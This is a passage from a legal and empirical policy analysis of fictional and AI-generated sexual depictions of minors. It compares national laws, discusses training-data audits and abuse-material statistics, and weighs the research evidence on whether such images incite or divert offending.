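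The judges found these purposes too weak to justify a conviction for 38 of the drawings. The figures were plainly fantasy characters, so making the drawings had involved no abuse. Viewers were much less likely to connect such figures with actual children, which made the insult to children in general much smaller. The risk that the drawings would be used to lure children did not justify so broad a limit on expression. The court also gave weight to manga's strong roots in Japanese culture and concluded that the ban did not cover possession of the 38 drawings.

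The child in the remaining drawing had realistic features, and the court found the picture as a whole true to life, so the ban covered it. But the statute excuses conduct that is justifiable in the circumstances, and the court excused the defendant, a manga expert who had only one such picture in a large collection. A collector with no professional reason to own it might well have been convicted.

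The Swedish test is wider than the American or British one, because the judges found the 39th picture realistic enough even though they still called it a drawing. A careful pencil portrait of an invented child could therefore be child pornography in Sweden but only possibly obscene in the United States.

Realism mattered to the court for two reasons. The first is evidential, since a lifelike picture may have been made using a real child. The second is that the court thought a lifelike picture insults children in general more than a cartoon does. That claim about meaning is much harder to establish, because someone who thinks sexual pictures of schoolgirls degrade all girls has little reason to exempt cartoons.

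### How the Dutch test loosened

In 1995 a member of the Dutch parliament, worried by what he called a craze from Japan, asked for a law against faked images. The justice minister replied that invented people need no protection. In 2002 parliament reversed itself and extended the child pornography offence to images in which a minor "appears to be involved" (Faassen, Reef and van der Wolf, 2021, *Virtuele kinderpornografie als behandelinstrument in de forensische psychiatrie*).

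The statute, whose wording Staatscourant (2010) reproduces, does not mention realism. The limit came from the minister, who assured parliament during the debates that the essential feature of virtual child pornography is that nobody can tell it from the real thing, and that cartoons and comic strips would stay lawful. The minister also conceded that people might disagree about a particular image and that judges would make the final decision.

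Judges then began to relax the limit. Van den Berge and de Zanger (2011), in *Net echt. Of toch niet?*, described lower courts that were loosening the test and looked to the Supreme Court for guidance. In a written answer in the 2012–2013 papers of the Tweede Kamer (the Dutch lower house), a minister also wrote that courts had for some time been asking how realistic an image was, rather than whether it was lifelike or indistinguishable from a real one.

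*Virtual abusive images of children, sexually explicit images in cartoon format* (2013), an English case note, describes a district court's acquittal of a man charged with possessing three cartoon images. The prosecution argued that the court should consider what the average citizen would think an image shows and whether the image could harm children in general. Under that approach, realism would hardly matter, because even a crude cartoon can make its subject clear.

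In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court kept the requirement that images be realistic. Parliament has since moved the offence from article 240b of the criminal code to a new article 252 (Kenniscentrum Cybercrime voor de Rechtspraak, *Art. 252 Sr (nieuw) / art. 240b Sr (oud)*).

### Germany's different lines for different acts

In Germany, distributing child pornography to the public is a crime even if it consists of cartoons, though the maximum sentence for unrealistic material is five years rather than ten. Possession is a crime only if the material shows a real event or one that is close to reality, so possessing a cartoon is legal.

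These rules apply to figures under 14. For figures aged 14 to 17, the ban on possession covers only material that shows a real event, so keeping a photorealistic picture of an invented sixteen-year-old is not an offence under it. The German code thus contains a real-child requirement, a realism test and a depiction-based ban, with the broader rules applying as the figure gets younger or the act more public. This complicated scheme reflects the view that the state needs better reasons to punish keeping a picture than to punish publishing it.

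Taiwan made a similar distinction in 2024, when it officially interpreted its law against the sexual exploitation of children as treating realistic images differently from ordinary comics and animation.

### South Korea counts animated characters

South Korea's law on sexual offences against minors also covers drawn characters. A man named Lim had shared pornographic animations between 2010 and 2013, some with teenage characters. The lower courts convicted him of distributing pornography and fined him five million won, but ruled that school uniforms and young faces were not enough to make the animations child pornography. The Supreme Court disagreed on 8 November 2019, holding that a drawn character counts as a minor if an ordinary member of society would see the character as one, based on appearance, clothing and story.

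The Korean and Swedish judges agreed about what the pictures in their cases showed. The Swedish court also considered what a conviction would achieve for children, while the Korean ruling depended on how an ordinary viewer would perceive the character.

Korean lawmakers are considering an offence that depends on realism and is not specific to children. Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, reports that Huh Young and nine other members of the ruling party introduced a bill against sexual images of fictional people who could be mistaken for real ones. Making or distributing such an image with AI or similar technology would carry up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. Possessing, buying or watching one would carry up to three years or 30 million won. In August 2026 the bill was before a subcommittee of the legislature's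 judiciary committee.

The bill's sponsors want to close a gap that a district court in Goyang exposed. Prosecutors had charged a man with sharing AI-generated images of nude women in a chat room. His lawyer said the women did not exist, and the court acquitted him because the evidence did not establish whether there were any real victims. Korea mostly closed this gap in 2019 for figures who look under age. The bill would mainly affect images of invented adults, and its penalties would apply even where everyone accepts that nobody is being impersonated.

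### Brazil's "real or fictitious" representations

Brazil has passed a law that goes further than Korea's bill for minors. According to the official record in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 3066, de 2025* (2025), the Senate approved the bill on 7 July 2026, and it became Law 15.487 on 6 August and took effect the next day.

Santos, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes sexuais e os limites do direito penal brasileiro*, explain that Brazil's new definition of material showing sexual violence against minors expressly covers "real or fictitious" representations produced, manipulated or generated with digital technology, including AI. As they describe it, the definition does not require the representation to look realistic. *Lei amplia punição a crimes sexuais online contra crianças; entenda* (2026), a guide from the government news agency Agência Brasil, adds that the representation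 must have a sexual connotation.

Projeto Comprova's *Animes e mangás não foram proibidos no Brasil* (2026), a fact-check by a group of newsrooms, rejects online rumours that Brazil had banned anime and manga. A school comic with no sexual content remains lawful, but sexual comics are a harder case. Artists now draw many comics on tablets, and a prosecutor could argue that the definition covers these drawings because they are fictitious representations made with digital technology. The same drawing in ink on paper would fit the wording less well, although any reason for punishing one applies to the other.

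In Brazil, producing the material carries four to ten years in prison, and possessing it carries three to six. A separate article on simulated sexual violence, which covers montage, altered pictures and AI, carries three to five. Generating a picture of an invented child seems to fall under both the production article and the simulation article. The courts will have to decide which applies, and that will determine whether the offense carries the same sentence as it would if the child were real.

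### When an AI image is fictional

An image generator produces pictures from patterns it learned from an enormous number of other pictures. Nobody can confidently trace a particular face back to its sources, whereas a manga artist can usually explain where a character came from. An AI-generated image can still be connected to real children in several ways, some much stronger than others.

The weakest argument for banning these images concerns the training data. If developers trained a model on a collection that included abuse images, then images of real victims contributed, however slightly, to what the model can do. This wrongs those victims, because someone copied and used the record of their abuse again without their consent. But it is a poor basis for deciding which images to ban, because it applies equally to a landscape generated by the same model. The argument supports duties on developers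 much better than it supports an offence for users.

The link to a real child is much closer when someone adapts a general model with pictures of one known victim so that it produces new abuse images of that child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, has reported that offenders share these adapted models, including models of victims whom police rescued years ago. Survivors then face new images of themselves in scenes that never happened. It would be a mistake to call these images fictional because they are computer-generated, since they clearly show a real person.

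The child need not have been abused. Software can put a pupil's face on an invented body, as in the Japanese school cases, or generate a new picture from ordinary photographs. Santos and colleagues point out that these techniques can fall under different legal rules even when viewers cannot tell the results apart. Brazil's main offence protecting adults from fake sexual images refers to "montage", and it is unclear whether that term covers a picture generated entirely by software. A law against altered images therefore works better if it depends on whether people can recognise the child rather than on how the picture was made.

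A generated face may resemble a living child by chance. The injury to her may be just as bad as if the likeness were deliberate, because her classmates will not care how it arose, but the maker did not choose her and may not know that she exists. A rule that requires the maker to have used her picture, or to have known of the likeness, would leave her without a criminal remedy for the making of the image. Once she has complained, anyone who continues to share it does so knowing that it resembles a real child.

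Finally, some photorealistic images have no traceable link to any particular child. Only these can be fully fictional, but some may show a real child whom investigators have not identified. The evidence in Goyang similarly left open whether images of adult women showed real people.

### The Stanford audit of 2023

Until late 2023, the idea that image generators had been trained on abuse images was mostly suspicion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, then examined a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers had used to train widely available models. He compared its contents with databases of known abuse material and had outside organisations check suspected matches.

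In December 2023 he reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which the outside checks had confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and the comparison could detect only abuse images already in a database. The suspected entries were still well under one in a million of the total.

The non-profit group that published the dataset withdrew it within days. With help from child-protection organisations, the group removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed entries, and released the cleaned version in August 2024. Models already trained on the old version did not change, and people who had downloaded that version could still use it.

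The audit established that abuse images were in the data, but not how much they affected what the models produced. A model trained on a cleaned dataset might still generate sexual images of children, because models combine things they learned separately. Judge Lee's suggestion in *Anderegg* that demand for AI images might create demand for real ones to train on would need different evidence, because the dataset's publisher gathered links automatically from the public web, with no sign that it wanted abuse images or paid anyone for them. His concern applies more to people who deliberately adapt a model using abuse images.

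### What the statistics count

Campaigners and governments often cite figures from two organizations to show how fast AI-generated abuse images are spreading. The IWF's analysts look at images and judge them against British law. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American clearing house to which US technology companies must report apparent abuse material on their services.

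| Organisation and period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| IWF, one month in 2023 | 2,978 images | AI images on a single forum that analysts judged criminal in the UK |
| IWF, 2024 | 245 reports, with 7,644 images | Reports in which analysts confirmed criminal AI-generated material |
| IWF, 2025 | 3,440 videos, up from 13 in 2024 | AI-generated videos that analysts judged criminal |
| NCMEC, 2023 | 4,700 reports | Reports with any connection to generative AI |
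| NCMEC, 2024 | 67,000 reports | The same |
| NCMEC, 2025 | More than 1 million reports | The same, with the vast majority from Amazon |

The 2023 IWF figure is the most informative about realism. Users posted 20,254 AI-generated images to the forum that month, and analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal. They classed 2,562 as pseudo-photographs and 416 as prohibited images under the 2009 act. About six in seven of the criminal images were therefore realistic enough to fall under the stricter law. A forum for offenders isn't a representative sample of what people make with AI, but the figures suggest that this group mostly wanted realistic images, whereas Galbraith's manga fans in Tokyo said they wanted unrealistic ones.

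NCMEC's figures are much larger and much harder to interpret, because its AI category covers failed requests to chatbots for illegal images, uploads of real abuse photographs to AI services, and finished synthetic pictures. The jump in 2025 came mainly from Amazon, which had scanned material it collected for training AI and found matches with known abuse images. Those reports concern old photographs of real children, so the million is not a count of synthetic images.

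Neither organisation separates invented children from real ones in these totals. An IWF video may show a known victim, an altered image of a schoolgirl or a child who does not exist. The figures are good evidence that criminal AI material is increasing, and especially that video has become easy to produce. They do not show how much material would remain without the images linked to an identifiable child, which matters most for deciding whether to ban wholly fictional images.

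### Searching for a child who does not exist

When police find an abuse image they have not seen before, they try to find out who the child is and whether the abuse is still going on. If the image is a convincing synthetic one, they can spend days looking for a child who does not exist. Such images can also lead officers to make the worse mistake of dismissing a photograph of a real child as a fake and ending the search.

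Police have too few people to investigate every convincing face in a folder of thousands of images. According to the Kenniscentrum Cybercrime voor de Rechtspraak, a specialist centre in the Dutch judiciary, Dutch police ran 193 investigations into makers and abusers in 2019, and 632 into people who possessed or distributed the material.

Governments have long expected this difficulty. Faassen and colleagues report that the Dutch legislature gave it as one of two main reasons for the 2002 amendment, arguing that real material would become hard to trace if fictional images looked the same. Ten years later, the minister conceded to parliament that distinguishing the two had not yet hindered effective investigation. The prediction was at least premature, but it may be coming true now that people can make thousands of lifelike images at home. The minister's answer predates this technology, so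 it is no guide to present conditions.

Even so, banning all photorealistic fictional images saves investigators time only if it reduces the number of those images. Under such a ban, an officer who opens a suspect's folder knows that all of it is criminal, but still has to work out which children are real and look for them. The ban might reduce the number of images from casual users and commercial services, which have something to lose. It will do less among people who already risk long sentences by trading real abuse images.

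Other measures help with the search itself. Brazil's August law lets police collect files from public online spaces without first asking a judge, according to Agência Brasil. Better detection of synthetic images would help in every country, whatever its law on fiction, although offenders will try to evade it.

### The defence that a computer made it

A ban on synthetic images makes prosecution easier because prosecutors don't have to prove that the child is real. If the law requires a real child, every defendant can claim that the picture is synthetic, and the prosecution has to prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. American prosecutors have faced this argument since 2002. They can usually answer it when an image shows a victim whom police have already identified. Appeals courts have also let jurors conclude from the pictures themselves that the children were real. This made sense when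 convincing fakes were rare, but it becomes less reliable as the software improves, because jurors can no longer rely on sight to tell real images from synthetic ones.

The Goyang case shows that the defence can succeed. It is only one case, and it concerned images of adult women. Those women may not have existed, in which case the acquittal was correct under the law as it stood. But a court in the same position would also have to acquit if the images showed a real but unidentified child.

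In 2002 the US Supreme Court answered this argument by saying that a government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. That reasoning is also persuasive outside American law. If a legislature believes that a wholly fictional image harms nobody, then punishing its owner to make other people easier to convict uses him as a tool. A legislature that believes such images do harm can ban them for that reason, without the argument from proof. The argument is therefore most useful where lawmakers are unsure about the harm and think a ban would sacrifice little of value.

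That may be a fair description of photorealistic images. A film-maker or novelist who wants to deal with child abuse can use suggestion, drawing or an adult actor, and rarely needs a picture that passes for a photograph of the crime. Banning such pictures therefore restricts expression, but only modestly. The argument does not apply to cartoons, because investigators do not mistake a manga character for a real child and defendants do not need to explain that a cartoon is not a photograph. Difficulty of proof can justify the line that Swedish and Dutch judges drew, but not the Korean ruling of 2019 or the bans on drawings in Canada and Australia.

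### Ways to help prosecutors without a full ban

The United States shifted the burden of proof to defendants in 2003. This is fairer to someone who generated a picture on his own computer than to someone who downloaded it. The person who generated it may still have the settings and earlier versions, and can reasonably be expected to produce them, while the person who downloaded it has no such records.

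A milder version would require the accused only to point to some evidence that the image is synthetic. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is not. Canadian law treated artistic merit this way before 2005. The rule would deny the defence to people who only assert that everything they own is fake, and an innocent maker could satisfy it easily. Prosecutors would still have a hard task whenever the accused had good evidence.

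Another possibility is a lesser offence for realistic images where the prosecution cannot prove that a child exists. The jury would not have to choose between a full conviction and an acquittal, and the court would not sentence the defendant on the assumption that there was a victim. Italy similarly reduces the penalty by a third for realistic virtual images made using pictures of minors or parts of them. But the Italian rule still requires that a real child's picture was used, so it would not help when an image's source is unknown. A lesser offence without that requirement would help, but it would also punish people whose images involve no real child, so it would need a justification other than making prosecution easier.

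Labels and built-in markers that identify AI output could help investigators sort files, as long as courts do not treat them as proof that an image is AI-generated. If markers guaranteed an acquittal, people who trade real abuse images would have a reason to add them to their files.

A legislature could instead punish that disguise directly. Brazil's new law increases sentences for sexual offences by between a third and two thirds when offenders mask their identity online to avoid detection. A similar increase for passing off a real abuse image as synthetic would punish people who obstruct the search for a child, without affecting anyone whose image really is synthetic. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the child exists, so the measure would deter the deception but not make it easier to detect.

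## Harm through effects: what the evidence shows

The difficulty of proving that an image shows a real child cannot justify a ban on cartoons, so governments that ban them mostly rely on the prediction that the images will lead some viewers to abuse children or will help abusers to do so. Some opponents of bans predict that the images will instead keep certain viewers away from children. These predictions contain five separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

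| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Incitement: viewing leads some people to abuse a child who would not otherwise have done so | People who start viewing go on to offend more than similar people who do not |
| Diversion: viewing keeps some people from abusing a child | Viewers go on to offend less than similar people, or offending rises after a ban takes the images away |
| Normalisation: viewing makes sex with children seem more acceptable | Attitudes change after viewing, stay changed and affect conduct |
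| Grooming: abusers show the images to children to break down resistance | Victims' accounts and case files, with signs that the images made a difference |
| Demand: fictional images raise or lower demand for real abuse material | Viewers of fiction move on to real material, or give it up, more often than similar people |

All five could be true at once. The same comic might calm one reader and encourage another, and a third might show it to a child.

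A randomised experiment could test incitement and diversion directly, but it would mean giving such images to people attracted to children and then counting how many children they abused. *Sexual fulfilment, wellbeing and risk considerations for people with sexual attractions* (Woodward, Lievesley and colleagues, 2024) describes how law, research ethics and stigma limit what anyone can learn about this group. Researchers have had to rely instead on national crime figures, the records of convicted men and anonymous surveys.

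### Crime figures from Prague and Tokyo

The best-known evidence for diversion comes from the Czech Republic. Under communism the state banned all pornography, and even pictures of naked bodies were hard to find. The ban ended with the regime in late 1989, and for nearly two decades afterwards Czechs could lawfully possess even child pornography. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2010) compares police figures from roughly fifteen years before the change with figures from the eighteen years after it.

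Reported child sexual abuse fell sharply after 1989, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Reported rapes jumped briefly, then returned to their earlier level of about 500 to 750 a year, although the number of men had grown. Robberies, assaults and murders linked to robbery all increased. The authors concluded that some potential offenders use pornography as a substitute for crime. They opposed using real children to make pornography, but suggested that artificially produced material might serve the same purpose.

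The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The study had no data on how many Czechs owned child pornography, let alone drawings of children, and its main measure of supply was one publisher's magazine sales. Reports of child abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, when the ban was in full force. The revolution also changed the police, the economy and family life. The study attributes the rise in the late 1990s to a government campaign against child prostitution, so recorded abuse partly reflected what officials were looking for.

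Most sexual abuse of children is never reported to the police, so trends in reports are hard to interpret. If the share of victims who report it rises from one in ten to one in five, recorded abuse doubles even if the number of victims stays the same. In the Czech Republic, support groups for victims appeared after 1989 and people discussed sexual crime more openly, which should have increased reporting. Reports fell instead, so the decline in abuse may well have been real, but this does not show what caused it.

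Opponents of a ban make a similar argument from Japan. Diamond and Ayako Uchiyama reported in 1999 that recorded rapes there fell from 4,677 in 1972 to 1,500 in 1995, while pornography, including sexual comics, became much easier to buy. This is decent evidence against the idea that a large trade in such comics must produce a visible rise in sexual crime, but poor evidence that the comics prevented any.

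A fall in national crime figures could hide any offences caused by comics. Suppose that an ageing population and better policing prevent 300 offences a year in some country, while comics cause 50. Recorded crime still falls by 250. National figures also cannot show whether the people who read the comics are the people who stopped offending. Surveys of individuals may suggest the opposite of the national trend. Bártová, Androvičová and colleagues (2021), in *The Prevalence of Paraphilic Interests in the Czech Population*, found that Czech men's use of pornography was associated with almost every unusual sexual interest they measured, including an interest in child abuse. This doesn't prove incitement, because the interest may have come first.

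Comparing England and Scotland would be more informative about drawings, since England made possession a crime in 2010 and Scotland did not. It would still be a weak test, because the ban may have changed very little about what people look at. Police seldom enforce the English offence on its own, and people in both countries can find the same pictures online.

### Men convicted over images of real children

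Research on incitement mostly follows men whom the police have caught with images of real abuse. *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) pooled the existing studies. Official records showed that 12% of 4,464 online offenders had an earlier contact offence, meaning a sexual offence involving physical contact with a victim. In six studies that asked the men themselves, 55% of 523 admitted one. Within one and a half to six years of being caught, 4.6% of 2,630 men had committed a new sexual offence of some kind and 2.0% a new contact offence.

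Neither figure measures the effect of the images, though supporters of a ban can cite the 55% and opponents the 2.0%. The 55% would include a man who abused a child years before he saw any such image. The 2.0% leaves out undetected offences, and it describes men who had already been caught and knew that the authorities were watching them.

A larger, later analysis, *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025), combined 30 samples with 25,978 people. Over about five years, official records showed a new contact offence for 1.5% of them. Among people who already had both a contact offence and an image offence, 8.8% committed another contact offence, compared with 0.6% of those whose only sexual offences involved images. If looking at abuse images regularly drove people to abuse children, the 0.6% figure should be higher, although it is an underestimate because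 some crimes go undetected. For new image offences, the self-reported rate was 38.3%, compared with 4.1% in official records. Only two studies had asked people about new contact offences, and they found rates of 3.8% and zero.

The US Sentencing Commission, which advises federal judges on punishment, also found that many offenders had a history of sexual abuse or exploitation but few were arrested for a new sex offence. Its 2012 report found that 35.1% of people sentenced in 2010 for possessing, receiving or distributing child pornography had also engaged in sexually abusive or exploitative conduct. *Federal Sentencing of Child Pornography*, which the Commission published in 2021, reports a share of 48.0% for 2019. But only 4.3% of 1,093 such offenders released or placed on probation in 2015 were arrested for a new sex offence within three years.

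The rise from 35.1% to 48.0% may reflect police priorities rather than users becoming more dangerous. Police cannot investigate everybody, so they may prioritize suspects who seem likely to be abusing a child. Baskurt and colleagues give this as one possible reason why recent studies find more reoffending than older ones.

A hypothetical example shows how strong such selection can be. Suppose 100,000 people view abuse images and 2,000 of them, or 2%, also abuse children. Police catch 20% of the abusers but only 0.5% of the rest, because abusers' victims come forward and officers then search the abusers' computers.

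| | Number | Caught | People in the convicted sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| View images and abuse children | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Only view images | 98,000 | 0.5% | 490 |

A researcher who studies the 890 convicted people will find that 45% of them have abused a child, although only 2% of all viewers have. The figure would still be 45% if 2% of people who never look at such images also abused children, in which case viewing and abuse would be unrelated.

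Viewers greatly outnumber convicted people. *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld*, a study of minors who sought help over their use of abuse material, cites a representative Czech survey in which 3.1% of men said they had viewed sexual material involving prepubescent children in the past six months. That would be more than 100,000 men.

Selection does not explain the whole link, however. *Scoring Algorithms to Optimize Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest in Children* reports a survey of men who were not recruited through the courts. In the survey, 2.3% said they had used abuse material, 1.5% reported sexual contact with a child and 0.7% reported both. So about 30% of the men who used the material also reported contact, against fewer than 1% of those who did not. A sexual interest in children could lead to both without either causing the other, but anyone who finds a man with real abuse images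 has good reason to ask whether a child near him is safe.

This research is weak evidence about drawings. In *Drawing the Line on Virtual Child Pornography*, Malamuth and Huppin (2007) asked whether research could supply the stronger link between fictional images and abuse that the US Supreme Court had asked for in 2002. They knew of no study of virtual images and openly assumed that results for real ones would apply, because the American law they were discussing covered only images that a viewer could not tell from photographs. The assumption is sensible for those images, at least where the viewer believes the child is real. It does not justify applying the same results to manga readers, who know that the character is invented and may like her for that reason.

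### People who view only fictional images

Until recently, hardly anyone had studied these viewers. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (Christensen and Vickery, 2023) drew on 160 newspaper articles, so it covers only cases that police and reporters noticed. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* (Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and found a lack of data on any kind of fictional material. The closest evidence in the review concerned owners of childlike dolls, who expressed less inclination to abuse a child than non-owners with the same attraction. However, owners may differ from non-owners in many other ways, and findings about dolls may not apply to pictures.

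The most direct comparison so far is a conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025), which draws on an anonymous survey of 2,949 people from a darknet forum for people attracted to children. About 40% said they had viewed only fictional material, which included animation and AI-generated images. Almost all the others said they had viewed both fictional and real material, and 12 said they had viewed only real material.

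| Reported conduct | Fictional only | Fictional and real |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact with a child offline | 0.5% | 7.9% |
| Sexual conversation with a child online | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| Charged with a sexual offence | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The difference is large and hard to reconcile with the belief that everyone who looks at such drawings will go on to abuse children, but it does not show that the drawings are safe. Anyone who began with fiction and moved on to real images would be in the second column by the time of the survey, so the first column contains only people who had not moved on. Because the survey was taken only once, it cannot show how many of them would do so later. It also had no comparison group of people with the same attraction who viewed neither kind of material.

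Other answers in the survey are less reassuring. Asked to rate their inclination to watch pornography depicting a real child on a scale from one to five, 58% of those who had viewed only fiction chose the lowest point, but 7.5% chose the highest. People in the mixed group were also more likely to know somebody who possessed real material and to excuse sexual chats with children. Those differences remained after the researchers controlled for the other risk factors they had measured. People's contacts and beliefs may therefore matter more than the pictures, although people could also have met those contacts while looking for the pictures.

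*Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials* (Lievesley and Harper, 2026) reports two surveys of people attracted to children, with 265 and 733 participants. In the second, people who used more fictional material said they were more willing to offend, but this association disappeared once the analysis accounted for other traits. People with more permissive attitudes towards sex between adults and children reported greater willingness to offend, and people who were more sexually satisfied reported less.

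This result may support the diversion claim. But if fictional material makes some viewers more permissive, and permissive views make them more willing to offend, an analysis that holds attitudes constant would remove that effect. The study also measured stated willingness, not conduct. Following the same people for several years, and asking repeatedly about their viewing and attitudes, would help show whether the viewing or the attitudes came first.

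Sexologisk Klinik, a Danish clinic that treats sexual disorders, reported that it had found no evidence that fictional images "alone can lead people to conduct sexual assaults on children". The government commissioned the report after a justice minister demanded a ban, according to Anime News Network's *Drawings do not encourage child abuse* (2012). Denmark's social affairs minister, Karen Hækkerup, had said that people with paedophile tendencies eventually lose satisfaction in looking at such pictures and want to try the real thing.

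The Copenhagen Post's *cartoon paedophilia harmless* (2012) made a stronger claim than the clinic had. The clinic had looked for evidence of incitement and found none, but almost nobody had collected any at the time. The word "alone" also leaves open that the images might affect someone already close to offending. Still, Hækkerup had stated her theory as fact, and the government's own experts could not support it.

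Therapists have little evidence for judging an individual patient's risk. Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders*, a government summary of the 2011 analysis, warns that most tools for predicting reoffending assume an identifiable victim and cannot be applied to somebody whose only offences involve virtual images. Treatment records often combine real and fictional material. *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* reports that 27 of 40 clients had looked for child sexual material, but counts both kinds together.

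### Whether viewing changes attitudes

Normalisation is easier to test than incitement, because researchers can measure how people think without waiting for someone to commit a crime. In *The effects of exposure to virtual child pornography on viewer cognitions*, Paul and Linz (2008) showed some students pornography with adult women who looked under age, and others ordinary adult pornography. Both groups then saw non-sexual pictures of girls, each followed by a briefly displayed word to recognise. Students who had watched the young-looking performers recognised sexual words faster after seeing a girl, because the pornography had strengthened a mental link between children and sex, at least for a while.

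The researchers had predicted that viewing would make the students more accepting of child pornography and of sex with children, but it did not. A faster reaction to a word in a laboratory does not show that a person's beliefs have changed, still less that the person will commit an assault. The performers were also real adults on film. A cartoon might have a weaker effect because it looks less like a child, while repeated viewing by someone attracted to children might have a stronger one.

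*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) makes the best modern case for the normalisation claim. Its argument is more about how viewers excuse their behaviour than about whether they approve of abuse. Many people who view real abuse images do not think that abuse is right, but tell themselves that their own viewing hurts nobody. An AI-generated image makes that excuse much easier to believe. Someone held back by conscience or fear of the law might start with AI-generated images because they seem safe, meet others online who encourage each other, and gradually lose that inhibition.

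This is a plausible account of how a particular person could come to offend, and it does not require pictures to change everyone who sees them. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence directly linking such excuses to offending. Its strongest data, from a 2022 survey by Insoll and colleagues, show that users of abuse material who view it more often, or view more extreme material, are also more likely to seek contact with children. However, the survey covered users of real abuse material, and people with the strongest interest may be more likely both to view more material and to seek contact.

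A broader claim is that a trade in such images makes a whole society more tolerant of abuse. Japan, where such manga has been sold openly for decades, does not seem to fit this claim. Most respondents to this year's Child Fund Japan survey still wanted a complete ban. But a small group of heavy users could become more tolerant while general opinion stays strict, so the survey does not test the narrower claim about users.

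### Images as a tool for grooming

Abusers can use sexual cartoons to groom children, but lawmakers need to know how often this happens and whether the cartoons make abuse more likely. An abuser without one could use ordinary pornography, presents or attention instead. If he would have succeeded anyway, banning the cartoon would not prevent the abuse. However, a cartoon may be more effective than these alternatives with a young child, because children trust cartoons.

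Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite reports of offenders using synthetic images to desensitise children and to blackmail them. They give a rate only for blackmail. In reports of financial sexual extortion where investigators could identify the tactics, 11% involved threats with a fabricated sexual picture of the child. These pictures are altered images of real children. The threat works because the victim's friends would recognise the face, so a picture of an invented character could not be used this way.

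The evidence shows a serious problem with altered images, but it doesn't establish how many people who keep drawings ever show one to a child. Police files could help answer that if investigators routinely recorded which images an abuser used and what the child remembered of them.

### Demand for real abuse material

Fictional images might replace real ones in the market, as the US Supreme Court expected in 2002, or they might lead viewers to seek out real ones.

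Viewers of abuse material have described both escalation and diversion. Between June 2025 and January 2026, the Finnish organisation Protect Children surveyed 20,592 adults who had searched for or viewed such material. *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, Soloveva's slides summarising the survey, reports that three in ten had viewed AI-generated material. Some called it a gateway, and one said that the novelty wears off. Yet in Protect Children's *2KNOW*, which draws on another anonymous survey, many respondents said they looked at abuse material to avoid harming a child directly. Anyone in their position would like to believe that excuse, and the images they were talking about had already harmed a child when they were made. Self-reports like these are not enough to prove either escalation or diversion.

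Ofcom's *Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2026) presents the later survey as a study of people actively searching for abuse material. This also limits the survey, because it would not normally include someone who was content with drawings and never looked for anything else. Its respondents are therefore likely to report moving beyond drawings more often than viewers of drawings in general would.

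Three in five respondents could not tell AI-generated images from real ones, so for them the two are interchangeable, as the Court's prediction supposed. But this also means that a person who tries to view only synthetic images may unknowingly view real victims, and that sellers can pass off one kind as the other. This risk is limited to photorealistic images, since a viewer who wants fiction can be sure of getting it with drawings.

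Ó Ciardha and colleagues also fear that people who sell AI-generated images and make them to order will increase demand for real abuse. These sales show that a market for synthetic images exists. To learn how it affects the market for real abuse material, researchers would need to know whether customers buy less of that material than before and whether producers make less, but neither group discloses this.

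### Adding up effects nobody has measured

Suppose N people use fictional images. On average, each person's use causes e extra offences against children and prevents s. The net change in offences is then:

**N(e − s)**

The net effect of the images depends on whether the rate of offences they cause (e) is higher than the rate they prevent (s). For example, if use by 100,000 people caused five offences per 10,000 users and prevented three, children would suffer 20 more offences. If it caused three and prevented five, they would suffer 20 fewer.

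A difference this small is almost impossible to detect. If 1% of comparable non-users commit an offence during a study, a researcher would have to follow nearly four million users and as many non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting two more offenders per 10,000 users. Every participant would also have to report truthfully. The largest analysis of convicted offenders covers about 26,000 people. A study that finds no effect can therefore rule out a large effect, but not one this small, which could still mean serious harm to 20 children.

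The average can also mislead by hiding opposite effects on different users. If the images prevented nine offences among 90,000 users and caused ten among another 10,000, the total would rise by one. Banning them for everyone would reduce the total by one. Banning them only for the second group would reduce it by ten, because the images would still prevent nine offences in the first group.

Malamuth and Huppin thought the research showed that pornography affects some men much more than others, and argued for treating convicted sex offenders differently from the general public. For example, a court could forbid such images as a condition of release. This requires a way to recognise people at risk of offending. A previous contact offence is a fairly good sign, judging by the gap between 8.8% and 0.6%, but it can't be used to protect the first victim.

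A ban stops only some people from using the images, and they may be the cautious ones for whom the images were least dangerous. A few people may switch to real abuse material, reasoning that both are illegal anyway. In countries where a drawing and a photograph carry the same maximum sentence, someone who has already broken the law has less reason to stay with fiction. Lighter penalties for drawings would weaken the incentive to switch.

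### Who has to prove the case

Nobody knows whether e is larger than s, so the outcome depends on how the law handles that uncertainty. This is how the Canadian and American supreme courts could reach opposite results from similar evidence.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who say the images are harmless, calling this an extraordinary claim that "demands extraordinary evidence". Their position rests on a precautionary argument. Sexual abuse can damage a child for life, and later research cannot undo the damage, while most fictional images of this kind have little value to anyone but their users. On this argument, a legislature should risk banning harmless pornography rather than risk allowing material that might lead to the abuse of children.

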